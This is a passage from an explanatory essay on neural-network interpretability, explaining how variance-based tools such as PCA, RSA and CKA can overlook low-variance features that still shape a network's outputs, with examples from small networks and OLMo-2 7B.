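A feature can account for little variance and still matter to the output, a more basic problem that better baselines do not remove. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. Each fact controlled one output, and the networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

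In the layer just before the outputs, the easy fact explained more than 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, divided entirely by the easy fact, so it did not reveal that the network also computed the hard one.

Similarity scores have the same weakness. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that, under RSA, networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. CKA can exaggerate the imbalance because it squares covariances. Suppose two networks share an easy feature with a variance of 50, and each also has a hard feature with a variance of 5 that is unrelated to the other's. Their CKA is 50²/(50² + 5²), or 0.99, although they share only one of their two features. Each network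 would have a participation ratio of 1.2.

The gap arises partly because networks usually learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Networks can also compute a hard feature through different intermediate steps. This spreads the feature's variance over more directions and makes networks that do the same task look less alike.

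Li and colleagues found a related pattern in language models. OLMo-2 7B answered 97.0 per cent of a set of multiple-choice science questions correctly, and 96.6 per cent after they removed the ten directions with the most variance. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 15.5 per cent. The information needed to answer the questions was therefore available in directions that a PCA plot would not show.

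It is debatable whether the imbalance is a bias in the network. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that it reflects real differences between the features, and that overriding a feature with more variance takes a larger disturbance. The easy feature also affects the output, so a high similarity score can correctly indicate that two networks share part of their computation, but it does not measure how much they share.

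A linear probe would easily find the hard feature, because the network's final layer reads it linearly, but the researcher would have to think of the feature first. Giving every direction equal weight also amplifies noise, so it is not a general solution. Cosine similarity, which is less driven by variance, did not remove the bias in the experiments. Interventions can show that a feature matters, but researchers usually choose which features to test from the same variance-based analyses.

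Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking whether the features found so far account for all of it. In their small network, this check would immediately show that the leading components leave one of the two outputs unexplained. The check is much harder to apply to a language model, because its behaviour is too varied to list in full.
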